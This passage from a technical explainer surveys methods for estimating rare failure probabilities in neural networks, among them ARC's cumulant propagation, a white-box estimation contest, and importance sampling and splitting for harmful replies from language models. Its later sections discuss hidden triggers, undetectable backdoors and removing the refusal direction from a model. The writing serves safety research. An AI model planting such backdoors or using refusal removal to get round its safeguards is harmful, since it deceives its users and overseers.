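The third-order cumulants make a large difference at these probabilities. Suppose a weighted sum is normal except for a skewness of 0.02, which would be invisible on a graph. The threshold function's Hermite expansion gives the probability of exceeding a standard deviations as

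H(a) + (0.02/6)(a² − 1)φ(a),

where H is the normal tail probability and φ is the height of the bell curve. At a = 4.75, the skewness raises the estimate from 1.0 to 1.4 in a million. At a = 8, the correction is 1.7 times as large as the normal value itself. With a skewness of −0.02 the formula would then give a negative probability. Farther out one needs more and more orders, so the method's reach into the tail is limited.

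This test involved one neuron of a random network crossing a threshold. The output of such a network is close to normally distributed at these probabilities, as Winer and Hanin's results also suggest. The algorithm therefore only had to extend a smooth curve, rather than find an unusual combination of features learned in training.

### The White-Box Estimation Challenge

ARC knew that its method gets worse with depth, and in 2026 it set up a public contest with AIcrowd, a machine learning competition platform, to find a better one. Contestants receive the weights of random ReLU networks and estimate the mean output of every neuron in the final layer, within a fixed budget of arithmetic operations. The score is the squared error multiplied by the share of the budget used, or by a set minimum share if the contestant uses less. Any method is allowed, including sampling. The organisers wrote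 in *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* that they strongly expected the best possible algorithms to avoid sampling entirely.

In the first phase of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge, the networks had 32 layers of 256 neurons each, and the best methods tended to be variations on sampling, according to AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* (2026). *Variance reduction beats closure refinement* describes how one contestant began with an analytic estimator and ended with a sampler that scored 23 times better.

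*A technique census of Phase 1*, a contestant's survey of the published methods, reports that the gain from ARC's third-order algorithm fell from 46-fold at a depth of 4 to 1.3-fold at a depth of 32. The fourth-order version ran out of memory at a depth of 32, even with 122 GB. The third-order gain fell partly because an error in a neuron's mean passes through later layers almost unchanged, so the errors of all 32 layers build up. Attempts to correct the means along the way often made the estimates worse, because errors from different layers had been partly cancelling each other.

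The successful samplers were more refined than plain random sampling. These networks have no constant terms, so doubling the input doubles the output, and one can average over the input's length exactly and sample only its direction. Two teams independently chose the same fixed set of 66,048 evenly spread directions. The survey covers only published methods, so it omits the top entries, which had not been published.

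For the second phase, the organisers made the networks wider (1,024 neurons per layer) and shallower (16 layers) to give cumulant methods a better chance, and this changed the result. In *Everything we tried*, 504aldo describes an entry that ranked about tenth in September 2026 and scored more than 200 times better than pure sampling.

Adding third-order cumulants accounted for most of the improvement. With means and covariances alone, the squared error was 3.9 × 10⁻⁶. Third-order cumulants reduced it to 4.5 × 10⁻⁸, and a fourth-order approximation that takes little compute halved that. ARC's own third-order algorithm would have used 3.7 times the compute budget at this size, but 504aldo reduced this to a quarter of the budget. The largest saving came from rearranging the calculation so that it needs four large matrix products instead of about seven, with no loss of accuracy. Compressing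 the contributions of earlier layers and using a faster way to multiply matrices reduced the compute further. Anthropic's Claude wrote all the code under 504aldo's direction. These scores are from the public leaderboard, whereas the prizes depend on a separate run with new networks.

The conjectured error bound fits this pattern. The ratio of depth to width was 1/8 in the first phase and 1/64 in the second. ARC's experiments, which used four layers of 256 neurons, also had a ratio of 1/64. The case for using cumulants instead of sampling is now strong for networks like those in the second phase. But the contest measured average outputs rather than rare ones, and all the networks were random.

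### Trained networks

ARC does not expect the current form of cumulant propagation to work on trained networks. The method assumes that low-order cumulants matter most, but training can make particular high-order ones large.

For example, suppose three neurons are each on half the time and any two are independent, but after training the number that are on is always odd. All three are then on with probability 1/4. A second-order method would estimate 1/8, because the means and covariances are the same as for three independent neurons. If a failure requires ten independent triples like this to be fully on at once, the estimate is about 1,000 times too low. Including third-order cumulants would fix this case, but a similar parity constraint on four neurons would require fourth-order cumulants, and so on.

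By late 2025, ARC had got only as far as a network with one very wide hidden layer, where gradient descent trains only the output weights. ARC writes the output as a polynomial in the inputs, with coefficients recorded during training, and calculates the output's cumulants from those coefficients. That calculation is an infinite sum, and ARC had only partly worked out how to approximate it efficiently.

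The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has also studied the small trained networks in its *AlgZoo*, which have fewer than 1,500 parameters and perform simple tasks, such as finding the position of the second-largest number in a list. ARC examined three of them in detail and fully understands the smallest but not the largest. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (Winer, 2026) still describes estimating the probability of catastrophic failure in a powerful model as a hoped-for result.

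### Comparison with the spin-glass methods

| Method | What it assumes | Works on one given network? | Does more computation reduce the error? | Accuracy for rare failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BP and AMP | Nearly independent influences on each variable | Yes | Not once the messages have settled, unless one adds loop corrections | Proved only for log Z per variable, in some random problems |
| Replica method | Random weights and very wide layers | No, it describes a family | No, it would need new formulas for finite width | Gives the exponent for a typical network |
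| Deduction–projection | Random constraints from a symmetric distribution | Yes | Yes, by keeping more terms | No useful guarantee below 1/N |
| Cumulant propagation | Random weights and layers much wider than the network is deep | Yes | Yes, by adding orders, if the network is wide enough | Under 30% error at about 2 in a million in one test |
| Sampling | Only that one can draw inputs | Yes | Yes | Relative error of about 1/√(Np) |

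Cumulant propagation describes ordinary inputs and extrapolates into the tail, whereas message passing and the replica method describe the failing inputs directly. The difference is large when failures are extremely rare.

Suppose a last neuron counts how many of the 100 random neurons in the earlier example are on. If we ignore the small correlations between the neurons, this count has a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 5. All 100 being on is 9.9 standard deviations above the mean, counting from 99.5. Under a normal distribution, the probability of this is about 2 × 10⁻²³. The correct value is 2⁻¹⁰⁰, or 8 × 10⁻³¹, so the estimate is about 26 million times too high. Including the third-order cumulant of the count would not help, because it is zero. AMP avoids this problem because it multiplies together one factor for each neuron.

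The two approaches meet in the partition function that Winer and Hanin used for random deep networks, the average of exp(−βH) over inputs, where H is the network's output. Its logarithm is a series in β whose coefficients are the cumulants κ₁, κ₂, κ₃, … of the output:

log Z = −βκ₁ + β²κ₂/2 − β³κ₃/6 + …

Cumulant propagation estimates the first few terms for a specific network, while the replica method gives the whole curve for a typical network. The first few terms may be enough for a failure probability of one in a billion, where β is small, but not for 10⁻⁴⁰. For probabilities that small, one would want a method that follows the curve to large β using the network's own weights. Message passing might do this if its independence assumption holds for those weights.

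## What do sampling methods achieve on language models?

In plain sampling, nearly every run uses an input that doesn't make the model fail. Most researchers who estimate rare failures of language models avoid this by sampling from a different distribution, in which failures are common, and then correcting the estimate for the change. Message passing would have to beat these methods rather than plain sampling.

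### Importance sampling

Suppose we want the failure probability p under D but draw N inputs from another distribution q, called the proposal. Importance sampling counts each failure as D(x)/q(x) instead of 1:

estimate = (1/N) Σᵢ C(M(xᵢ)) × D(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ), with each xᵢ drawn from q.

The average of this estimate is exactly p, provided that q gives some probability to every failing input that D can produce.

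For example, suppose a network has 30 independent inputs, each on with probability 1/2, and fails only if all of them are on. Then p is 2⁻³⁰, or 9.3 × 10⁻¹⁰. If the proposal turns each input on with probability 0.9, about 4.2% of the samples fail, and each failure has weight (0.5/0.9)³⁰ = 2.2 × 10⁻⁸. Multiplying the failure rate by this weight gives 9.3 × 10⁻¹⁰, which matches p. With 10,000 samples the relative error is about 5%. Plain sampling would need nearly 500 billion runs to match that.

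This proposal is the exponential tilt from physics. Let s(x) be the number of inputs that are on. Turning each input on with probability 0.9 multiplies the probability of x by 9 for every input that is on, and then rescales. In general,

q(x) = D(x) exp(βs(x)) / Z(β), where Z(β) is the average of exp(βs) under D.

Here β is ln 9, or about 2.2. With s = −H, this is the distribution that Winer and Hanin used for random deep networks. Putting it into the formula for importance sampling gives

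p = Z(β) × the average of C(M(x)) exp(−βs(x)) over inputs drawn from q.

So the sampler needs the same partition function that belief propagation would estimate from messages. In the example, Z is 5³⁰ because the inputs are independent. When s depends on the whole network, Z is unknown and drawing from q is difficult.

Yang and colleagues give a formula for how good a proposal is. If a share r of its samples fail, the squared relative error is

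(1/N) × [(1 − r)/r + χ²/r],

where χ² measures how unevenly the proposal covers the different failures. It is zero in the example, which has only one failing input. The ideal proposal draws only failing inputs, in proportion to D. A single sample would then be enough, but to build this proposal one would already have to know p.

### The first benchmark

In a 2025 paper at the machine learning conference ICLR, Wu and Hilton compared several estimators on three small language models with one, two and four layers. Only the inputs were random. They came from eight distributions, one of which was "He screamed:" followed by capital letters and punctuation. A "failure" meant that the model ranked one chosen token first, so the test needed no judge.

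To find the true probabilities, the researchers ran each model on 2³² (about 4.3 billion) random inputs from each distribution. They then picked 256 tokens per distribution with probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵. Each estimator could use about as much computation as 2¹⁶ (about 65,000) runs, which is too few for plain sampling to produce most of these tokens even once.

ARC's *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models* describes four methods. The first two use importance sampling, and the other two use activation extrapolation, which fits a distribution to the network's internal values on ordinary inputs and extends it into the tail.

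- ITGIS tilts each input token separately, according to how much it raises the target's logit on average.
- MHIS tilts by the target's logit on the whole input, so it can handle tokens that matter only in combination. It draws its samples with a random walk through possible inputs.
- QLD records the last layer's activations, splits each one into two uncorrelated parts, and recombines the parts from different inputs as if they were independent. From n real activations it gets n² synthetic ones, so 65,000 would give more than four billion.
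- GLD fits a bell curve to the gap between the target's logit and the highest logit.

The error score is the Itakura–Saito loss, R − ln R − 1, where R is the true probability divided by the estimate. An estimate ten times too low scores 6.7, and one ten times too high scores 1.4. An estimate of zero would have an infinite score, so Wu and Hilton adjusted each method's estimates with a fitted curve before scoring them.

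Both importance samplers, ITGIS and MHIS, did better than QLD, which did better than GLD. GLD barely beat using the best single constant for all tokens, which is what plain sampling does after the adjustment. ITGIS did better than MHIS on the smaller models and worse on the larger ones, probably because combinations of tokens matter more in larger models.

Parulekar and Liu point out that fitting the adjustment curve requires true probabilities, which nobody would have in practice. They found that without the adjustment, the importance samplers often gave estimates of exactly zero for the rarest tokens, because they never found an input that produced the token. QLD avoids zeros but tends to estimate too high, especially for the rarest tokens. Its two parts are uncorrelated but not necessarily independent.

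Parulekar and Liu's method uses splitting, which breaks a rare event into a series of easier steps. If each of thirty steps has a probability of one half once the previous steps have succeeded, the event has a probability of about 10⁻⁹. Their version starts with a population of last-layer activations drawn from a fitted distribution. It discards those furthest from producing the target token, copies the rest, and changes the copies at random while keeping them closer to producing the token than the discarded ones were. It then repeats the process.

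Splitting beat QLD or roughly tied with it on all three models when the error measure treated high and low estimates alike. QLD did better on the Itakura–Saito loss because its errors are mostly in the direction that this loss penalizes less. The best estimator therefore depends on how much worse it is to miss a failure than to raise a false alarm. The activations that splitting finds may not correspond to any real text, so splitting can't always supply an example of the failure.

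At a probability of 10⁻⁹, the benchmark's reference values are based on about four observed cases, which gives a standard error of 48%. This is small compared with the estimators' errors, which vary from token to token by 0.6 to 3.1 orders of magnitude.

### Proposals made from the model itself

Most of the 2026 studies fix the prompt, so only the reply is random. The proposal is then another language model that fails more often. The weight of a reply is the product of the ratios between the two models' probabilities for each token, so small differences between the models compound. If the ratio is 1.1 at each of 100 tokens, the weight is about 14,000.

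Angell and colleagues build their proposal distribution by steering the original model. They find a direction in its internal activations that is associated with refusing requests, and partly remove it. To keep the importance weights from becoming extreme, they mix the steered model's token probabilities with the original's and can switch back to the original model after the first few tokens. They choose the settings using the harmful replies that trial versions of the proposal produce.

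They tested the method on five models, using the harmful requests and trained judge described earlier. Its estimates generally matched those from 10,000 ordinary replies, with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. About 500 samples were enough to estimate a probability near one in 10,000. The method also worked for estimating how often models produced flattery and made-up facts in reply to harmless prompts, again with a language model as the judge.

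However, the comparison leaves out every request that produced no harmful reply in 10,000 tries, so it confirms the method's accuracy only down to probabilities of about 10⁻⁴, where plain sampling is still practical. For Phi-4, a small model from Microsoft, the method estimated a 5 × 10⁻¹² chance of a harmful reply to one request, and no experiment has checked that estimate. The estimate for a reworded version of the same request was 1.5 × 10⁻³, 300 million times higher, so even a perfect estimate for one prompt is a poor guide to the risk from others that mean the same thing.

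Estimates for many prompts are more useful. If a share F of prompts have a risk below some threshold, the chance that at least one of n new prompts has a risk above it is 1 − Fⁿ. Angell and colleagues collected 7,725 reworded requests and used 30% of them to predict the highest risk among the rest. The predictions were reliable, but both groups of prompts came from the same distribution.

Yang and colleagues reached much rarer events by training the proposal. They changed the original model's weights step by step to raise a surrogate, a smooth quantity that tends to rise with the chance of failure. For example, if the failure is an agent gaining extra permissions and deleting important data, the surrogate could be the probability of the delete command. Training can therefore start without an example of the failure. They also penalized the altered model for concentrating on a few easily found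 failures.

They tested more than 300 events with independently estimated probabilities, some as low as 10⁻⁹, on GPT-2 Small and a 2.6-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 2. One family of events depends on whether particular tokens appear in the reply, which a program can check without a judge. For these events, at probabilities between 10⁻⁷ and 10⁻⁹, the method was on average over 800 times more efficient than plain sampling, counting training. On GPT-2, estimates from 128 samples were off by at most a factor of about 16 in 95% of runs, averaged over events rarer than 10⁻⁷. This is the strongest checked result so far for random replies, although the events are much simpler than a dangerous action by an agent.

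### Methods from statistical physics

Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, use the exponential tilt directly. They multiply the probability of each reply by exp(−λφ), where φ is a score for the whole reply and λ sets the strength and direction of the tilt. A model writes one token at a time, so it can't draw from this distribution directly. Instead, they use a method that physicists developed for the paths of moving systems:

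1. Start with any reply to the prompt.
2. Cut it at some point and let the model write a new ending.
3. Keep the new reply or return to the old one, with probabilities chosen so that the replies eventually follow the tilted distribution.

To turn the results into ordinary probabilities, they need Z(λ). It equals 1 when λ is zero, and for two nearby tilts

Z(λ₂)/Z(λ₁) = the average of exp(−(λ₂ − λ₁)φ) over replies sampled at λ₁.

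Multiplying Z(0) by a series of such ratios gives Z at strong tilts. Dorman and colleagues use a refined version that estimates all the Z values together from all the samples.

One experiment used a single prompt about a rhinoceros and a language model with eight million parameters, trained on children's stories. The unwanted behaviour was text that a standard formula based on word and sentence length rates as hard to read. With about 400 million generated tokens for each method, the tilted method measured probabilities orders of magnitude lower than plain sampling could. Some of the most extreme replies repeated one syllable dozens of times.

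Dorman and colleagues expect the lowest estimates to be right only to the order of magnitude, and doubling the length of the runs changed some of them by nearly their full value. The method also needs a score that rises gradually towards the failure, since a yes-or-no score gives the random walk no direction. When Yang and colleagues tried the method on their own events, it found no failures for events with probabilities below about 10⁻⁵.

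Splitting also works on language model replies. In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) pause the model at intervals and generate more continuations of the partial replies that look most likely to become harmful. Suppose 2 of 100 partial replies look suspicious. The method might continue 50 copies of the suspicious ones, each with a weight of 0.02/50 = 0.0004, and 50 of the others, each with a weight of 0.98/50. If five of the suspicious copies fail and none of the others do, the estimated failure probability is 5 × 0.0004 = 0.002.

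Liu and colleagues prove that the estimate is right on average however badly one sorts the partial replies, though bad sorting makes it less precise. They sort the partial replies using the model's internal activations, and count a reply as harmful if a learned evaluator scores it above a threshold. All the text comes from the original model, so one can reuse the samples with a different definition of harm.

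*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) describes a related method, RARETRAP, that works without access to the model's internals. It repeatedly restricts sampling to replies more severe than those in the last batch. In four tests on overlong or repetitive output, RARETRAP's average over five runs fell within plain sampling's 95% range.

### Extrapolating from a less safe model

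In *Predicting Rare LLM Failures with 30× Fewer Rollouts*, Pernice and Aranguri (2026) do not need to see the original model fail. They use Qwen 3 4B, a small open model, and a version of it with the refusal direction removed. At each token, they mix the two models' logits, with a share α from the original. This is also a form of exponential tilt, applied one token at a time.

They then measure how often the mixed model complies with a harmful request at values of α where compliance is fairly common. The logarithm of this rate falls roughly linearly as α rises, so they extend the line to α = 1, the original model. For example, if the rate were 10% at α = 0.5 and 1% at α = 0.7, the predicted rate for the original model would be about 3 in 10,000.

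Pernice and Aranguri took prompts to which the original model never complied in 100 tries, and asked which of them would produce at least one harmful reply in 100,000. Their method sorted the prompts as well as plain sampling did with up to 30 times as many replies. The "30×" refers to this sorting, not to the accuracy of the predicted probability. An estimator that was a thousand times too low for every prompt would sort them equally well.

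The method also beat importance sampling in this test, but the importance sampling drew from the less safe model without using the adjustments that Angell and colleagues use. GPT-5.4-mini judged the replies. Pernice and Aranguri acknowledge that the straight line is only an observation and may not hold elsewhere.

| Method | What is random | How one identifies a failure | Must it produce a failure? | Lowest probability checked |
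|---|---|---|---|---|
| ITGIS and MHIS | Inputs | Target token ranked first | Yes | 10⁻⁹ |
| QLD and activation splitting | Inputs | Target token ranked first | Not from a real input | 10⁻⁹ |
| Angell and colleagues | Replies | Language model as judge | Yes, from the steered model | About 10⁻⁴ |
| Yang and colleagues | Replies | Fixed rules and scores | Yes, from the altered model, but not before training | 10⁻⁹ |
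| Dorman and colleagues | Replies | Readability formula or the reply's own probability | Yes, by gradual steps | About 10⁻⁶ |
| Pernice and Aranguri | Replies | Language model as judge | Yes, from the mixed models | About 10⁻⁵, for sorting only |

### Failures that the search never reaches

All these methods can miss a kind of failure that their search does not lead to. Suppose the network with 30 inputs also fails whenever its first 20 inputs are all off. This happens with probability 2⁻²⁰, or about one in a million, which makes the true failure probability about a thousand times higher than before. But the proposal that turns each input on with probability 0.9 turns the first 20 all off only once in 10²⁰ samples. With 10,000 samples, the estimate would still be about 9.3 × 10⁻¹⁰, and repeated runs would agree to within about 5%.

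The estimate is still correct on average, because one sample in 10²⁰ would have a weight of roughly 10¹⁴ and make up the difference, but nobody will ever draw that sample. Yang and colleagues warn that stable weights among the observed failures therefore can't show that the proposal covers the others. Their penalty also cannot recover failures that the surrogate ignores.

The other methods have similar problems. Splitting gives few extra continuations to a reply that looks harmless until its last few words. Extrapolation from a less safe model measures only the failures that become common as one removes the safety training. QLD doesn't need a failing input, but it fits its distribution to activations from ordinary inputs, and a failure might produce activations unlike any of those.

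Drawing half the samples from D itself protects against the worst errors. Each failure then has a weight of at most 2, so a single sample can't dominate the estimate. But in the example, we would need about two million samples to expect one of the missing failures, twice as many as with plain sampling.

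## Can an estimator miss a failure hidden in trained weights?

Message passing, like the replica method and cumulant propagation, treats whatever it doesn't model as random. Training selects the weights, so a failure may depend on the relationships these methods leave out, and they could then miss it. Message passing doesn't search for failing inputs, though, so a misdirected search can't cause it to miss a failure.

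### Forty parity checks

Suppose a network has 1,000 input bits, each equally likely to be 0 or 1, and fails only on inputs that pass 40 parity checks. Each check covers two or more bits and requires an even number of them to be ones, or an odd number for some checks.

A check like this gives BP no information about any single bit. If the other bits are equally likely to be 0 or 1, their parity is equally likely to be even or odd, so the check's message to the remaining bit is (1/2, 1/2). Messages that start uniform therefore stay uniform. In the Bethe estimate, each check contributes a factor of 1/2 and everything else cancels. The estimated failure probability is therefore 2⁻⁴⁰, or about 9 × 10⁻¹³.

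This is correct if the checks are independent, as random ones almost always are. If each check covers a random half of the bits, the chance that any of the 40 follows from the others is about 10⁻²⁸⁹. But now suppose that only 30 of the checks are independent. The other ten are combinations of those 30, in the way that x₁ + x₃ must be even if x₁ + x₂ and x₂ + x₃ both are. There are two possibilities:

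- If the ten extra checks require what the 30 already imply, they exclude nothing. The failure probability is 2⁻³⁰, about one in a billion, which is 1,024 times BP's estimate.
- If even one of them requires the opposite, no input passes all 40 checks and the failure probability is zero. The must-differ triangle was a small example of this.

BP gives 2⁻⁴⁰ in both cases. If coin flips had decided whether each extra check requires an even or an odd number, all ten would agree with the other 30 with probability 2⁻¹⁰, and the average failure probability would be 2⁻¹⁰ × 2⁻³⁰ = 2⁻⁴⁰. BP's answer is therefore the exact average over a random family of networks, although no network in the family has that failure probability. A trained network's parities are not random, and training may have made them agree.

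Gaussian elimination, the standard method for solving linear equations, finds the right answer quickly. It picks a bit from one check and adds that check to every other check that covers the same bit, which cancels the bit from them. After 30 rounds and fewer than 1,200 additions, the ten redundant checks cover no bits, and each has become either a true statement (zero is even) or a contradiction (zero is odd). The counting problem is therefore easy, and the error comes from the estimator.

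Sampling also works poorly here, because tilting individual bits barely helps when the checks are long. For a check on 20 bits, turning each bit on with probability 0.9 instead of 0.5 raises the chance of an even number of on bits only from 50% to 50.6%.

Elimination works here because we know the conditions are parity checks. In a trained network, a check might be spread over many neurons, and an estimator would have to detect it before using elimination.

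### Revising an estimate when structure turns up

One response is to keep assuming randomness, but let the estimator change its answer when someone points out structure. ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* calls this kind of estimate a heuristic explanation. Its example is a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates with eight inputs, which outputs TRUE for all 256 input combinations. The last gate is an OR, so if we treat its two inputs as random, we expect TRUE only 75% of the time. But the lower half of the circuit is the negation of the upper half, so one of those two inputs is always TRUE. If FALSE were the failure, the first estimate of the failure probability would be 1/4, and the true value would be zero.

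ARC scores an explanation by adding the surprise in the explanation itself to the surprise that remains once we accept it, both measured in bits. With no explanation, the circuit's behaviour has 256 bits of surprise, one for each input. Noticing the final OR reduces the total to about 107 bits, and noticing the negation reduces it to 23.

Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators*, discuss what conditions an estimator that accepts such arguments should satisfy. Three of them are:

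- Linearity: the estimate of a sum equals the sum of the estimates.
- Respect for proofs: an argument that contains a proof that a quantity is at least zero should lead to an estimate of at least zero.
- Unpredictable errors: the estimator should not be able to tell in advance which way a new argument will move its estimate.

They illustrate this with the sum of the sixth decimal digits of √101, √102 and so on up to √120. With no further information, the expected value of each digit is 4.5, so the estimate is 90. A proof that the digit for √101 is 5 raises the estimate to 90.5, and proofs of all 20 digits bring it to the true value, 78.

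BP's answer to the parity problem meets the third condition. If an estimator is given only the fact that ten checks are redundant, its estimate should stay at 2⁻⁴⁰. If it is then given the fact that those checks agree with the rest, the estimate should rise to 2⁻³⁰, and if they conflict, it should fall to zero. The chance of agreement is one in 1,024, so the expected change is zero. An estimator can therefore meet the condition and still be wrong by a factor of 1,000 until someone supplies the right argument.

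Even combining known facts into an estimate can be too hard to compute. Christiano and colleagues studied estimates of the average of a product of normal variables with known correlations. They proved that it is #P-hard to compute an estimate that is a linear function of a few simple predictors and whose errors are uncorrelated with those predictors. They conjecture that allowing nonlinear estimates would not help.

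### A trigger that no fast algorithm can find

For some conditions from cryptography, no method like Gaussian elimination is known. A pseudorandom generator stretches a short string of bits into a longer one that no fast algorithm can tell from random bits. Suppose a network applies such a generator to its 100 input bits, gets 200 bits, and fails if they match a string y stored in its weights.

If y is a random string, almost certainly no input produces it and the failure probability is zero, because the generator can produce at most 2¹⁰⁰ of the 2²⁰⁰ possible strings. But if someone chose a secret input and stored the generator's output as y, that input makes the network fail, and the failure probability is at least 2⁻¹⁰⁰. Treating the 200 output bits as independent coin flips gives 2⁻²⁰⁰ in both cases, which is again the average failure probability over random strings y.

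No fast estimator can do much better. If one reliably gave a higher answer for the network with the secret input, it would also be a fast test for telling the generator's outputs from random strings, and by assumption no such test exists. This applies to any fast method that is given only the finished weights, including BP and cumulant propagation. The argument covers only failures too rare for sampling to detect, since sampling could otherwise tell the two networks apart, but those are the failures for which we need an estimator.

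A probability of 2⁻¹⁰⁰ would not matter if inputs were always random, but anyone who knows the secret input can use it at will.

In this example, a tester could notice that the network compares something with a stored string, but cryptographers have shown how to hide even this comparison. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) introduced models that generalise like the original but behave differently on a sparse set of inputs. According to *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2026), if users can only query the model, hiding such a backdoor requires only that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse.

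*Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024) describes a setting in which testers cannot efficiently tell a backdoored model from one without a backdoor, even with the complete architecture and weights. The construction requires indistinguishability obfuscation, a much stronger tool that rewrites a program so that its code reveals essentially nothing beyond what the program does.

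If the cryptographic assumptions hold, these results rule out a fast estimator that works on every set of weights. They don't show that ordinary training would produce a backdoor, because in all of them someone plants it deliberately. A defence also doesn't have to detect a backdoor, since the 2022 paper describes a way to neutralise backdoors while the model is running.

### The case that good estimates are impossible

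David Matolcsi worked at ARC as a theoretical researcher until January 2025 and left very sceptical of its plans. He then wrote three forum posts about the obstacles, and ARC recommends these posts to its readers. In them, he calls good low probability estimation extremely hard and potentially impossible.

One of Matolcsi's examples is the probability that ChatGPT, prompted with ten random English words, writes at least 100 words and ends with a death threat. A reply can reach that ending in so many unlikely ways that Matolcsi sees no hope of adding up their probabilities. Sampling methods have since made progress on similar but simpler questions. Yang and colleagues estimated the probability that particular tokens appear in a reply, down to 10⁻⁹. But their method has to produce examples of the event, which may be impossible for a failure with a hidden trigger.

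Another objection is that the failure probability depends on what people ask, and the weights may contain no information about that. Suppose a model misbehaves only on prompts with three rare properties, each of which occurs in 2 of 10,000 test prompts. If the properties are independent, the failure probability is 8 × 10⁻¹². If they always occur together, it is 2 × 10⁻⁴.

ARC used to reply that an estimator needs to know only as much as the model does. Matolcsi could not make sense of that standard after a year at ARC. ARC now distinguishes more clearly between knowledge of the inputs and knowledge of the model's computation. Winer would learn about the inputs from samples, because nobody has optimised the world to fool the testers, except perhaps by poisoning the data. The model's computation would still need a mechanistic explanation.

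A third problem is a trigger that testers can describe but not produce. ARC's example is a model that behaves catastrophically when its input contains the factors of RSA-2048, a published 617-digit number that nobody is known to have factored. A random 1,024-bit string is one of the two factors with probability 2⁻¹⁰²³. An estimator might get this probability right, but the signal would be far too small to train the behaviour away. ARC therefore wants to allow input distributions that nobody can feasibly sample from, such as prompts that contain the correct factors. An estimator that works from the weights might still be useful on such a distribution, where sampling is not. Matolcsi knew of no proposed way to make this work.

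Matolcsi's main worry in *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* (2025) is how to find explanations at all. A model may have learned that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth without having learned that gravity explains both. A search for the best explanation could waste all its resources rediscovering Newton's theory and never reach the part of the model responsible for planning deception. Matolcsi called this the problem of capacity allocation and saw no solution to it.

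### Building an explanation during training

ARC proposes to handle obfuscated weights by following the training process that produces them. In the example with the stored string, someone who sees only the finished network cannot tell whether y came from a secret input. If training chose the secret input and computed y from it, an algorithm that followed training could record that input.

The "train and explain" version of ARC's matching sampling principle makes this idea more precise. A training algorithm T turns a random seed s, which fixes the starting weights and the order of the data, into finished weights T(s). ARC conjectures that for every T there is an explaining algorithm E with these properties:

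1. E receives the same seed, so it can follow every step of training.
2. It takes at most a constant multiple of the time that T takes.
3. Its output, the explanation, is at most a constant multiple of the length of the weights.
4. An estimator that reads the weights and the explanation does at least as well as sampling, on average over seeds and over random questions about the network.

The questions are random because otherwise the explanation could just contain the answer. If E takes as long as T, the method doubles the training time, which ARC considers well worth it to avoid a catastrophe.

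The estimator has to accept the explanation without checking it. Suppose T tries many random sets of weights and keeps one with an unusually high failure rate. E can report that this happened, but there may be no short proof of it. ARC could instead have the estimator check the explanation, but that might multiply its running time by the number of weights, which would be impractical for a large model.

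In a 2026 reply under Matolcsi's post, an ARC researcher says the new plan no longer needs capacity allocation. Under this plan, the explanation describes the structure that training put into the model, whatever question someone later asks. The estimator handles details without structure, and covers more of them given more computing time. This answers the objection in principle, but makes the explanation more ambitious because it must now cover all the learned structure.

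ARC's conjecture also does not cover some hidden failures. An attacker could choose the secret input elsewhere and put only y into the training data, so the secret would never be part of training. The conjecture implies that a suitable E exists for each T, but does not show how to find it. Even a suitable E might not help with very rare failures, because an estimator that always outputs zero can do as well as sampling on them.

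### Structure plus randomness

An explanation could describe the trained weights as a random draw from a more structured distribution than the one used at the start of training, as the Alignment Research Center suggests. The estimator would then apply methods for random networks to the remaining randomness.

In the parity example, we can describe the network as having 30 random checks and ten combinations of them, instead of 40 random checks. Treating only the 30 as random gives the correct answer, 2⁻³⁰. This description is also shorter, because listing 40 checks on 1,000 bits takes 40,040 bits, while listing 30 checks and how to combine them into the other ten takes 30,330. ARC hopes that any structure that misleads an estimator also allows a shorter description of the weights.

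The proposal may fail if a network applies a one-way function to its own weights and uses the result. The structure that matters would be in the result, and a short description of the original weights might not reveal it. ARC concedes that the idea probably does not work exactly as stated.

### What ARC can do with trained networks

ARC's most developed attempt, mentioned earlier, is for networks with one very wide hidden layer. Training changes the output weights, while the hidden neurons keep their random weights. The explanation consists of the polynomial coefficients that the estimator needs, and it has enough room for them if the hidden layer has more neurons than the number of samples the estimator must match. If the hidden layer is enormous compared with the input, brute force can approximate the remaining infinite sum. For layers that are merely large, ARC was still looking in late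 2025 for a way to skip the terms that contribute almost nothing.

This is a theoretical result in progress, and ARC warned that the algorithm might be slower than sampling in practice. The result does not cover deeper networks, realistic inputs, or networks in which both layers are trained. Because the hidden neurons are random, it also does not cover cases where training builds a trigger into them.

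ARC has long seen finding structure in trained weights as the hard part. ARC's *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?* called finding specific enough explanations the natural candidate for the main technical risk. Winer wrote in 2026 that ARC did not fully understand even one non-trivial problem that requires identifying structure and using it in an estimate.

The cryptographic objection rules out a universal estimator, but it is a much weaker objection to a useful one. A visiting researcher who left ARC after three months unconvinced by heuristic arguments later changed their mind. They still expect cryptography, and Gödel's theorem that some true statements have no proof, to rule out any claim that every surprising behaviour has an explanation we can find. But mathematicians solve many equations in whole numbers even though no method can solve them all. The researcher would rather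 see ARC study particular systems than universal principles, and suggests models from statistical physics, where physicists already have ways to work out which parts are nearly independent.

In *Returning to ARC* (2026), Paul Christiano, who returned that year as ARC's executive director, describes its programme as two bets. The first is that all computational phenomena have good explanations, which Christiano thinks is very likely. The second is that finding an explanation is not much harder than finding the behaviour it explains, which Christiano thinks is less likely than not. Matolcsi recalls that ARC's researchers usually gave their ambitious plans a 10–20% chance of success. Christiano now puts the chance of reaching the most ambitious goals in time at about 10%.

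Christiano also says that ARC cannot yet exhaustively explain even the simplest trained networks, and that explaining the tiny AlgZoo models would be a huge milestone. He thinks that if the approach is going to fail, there is a good chance ARC will find out within 6 to 12 months.
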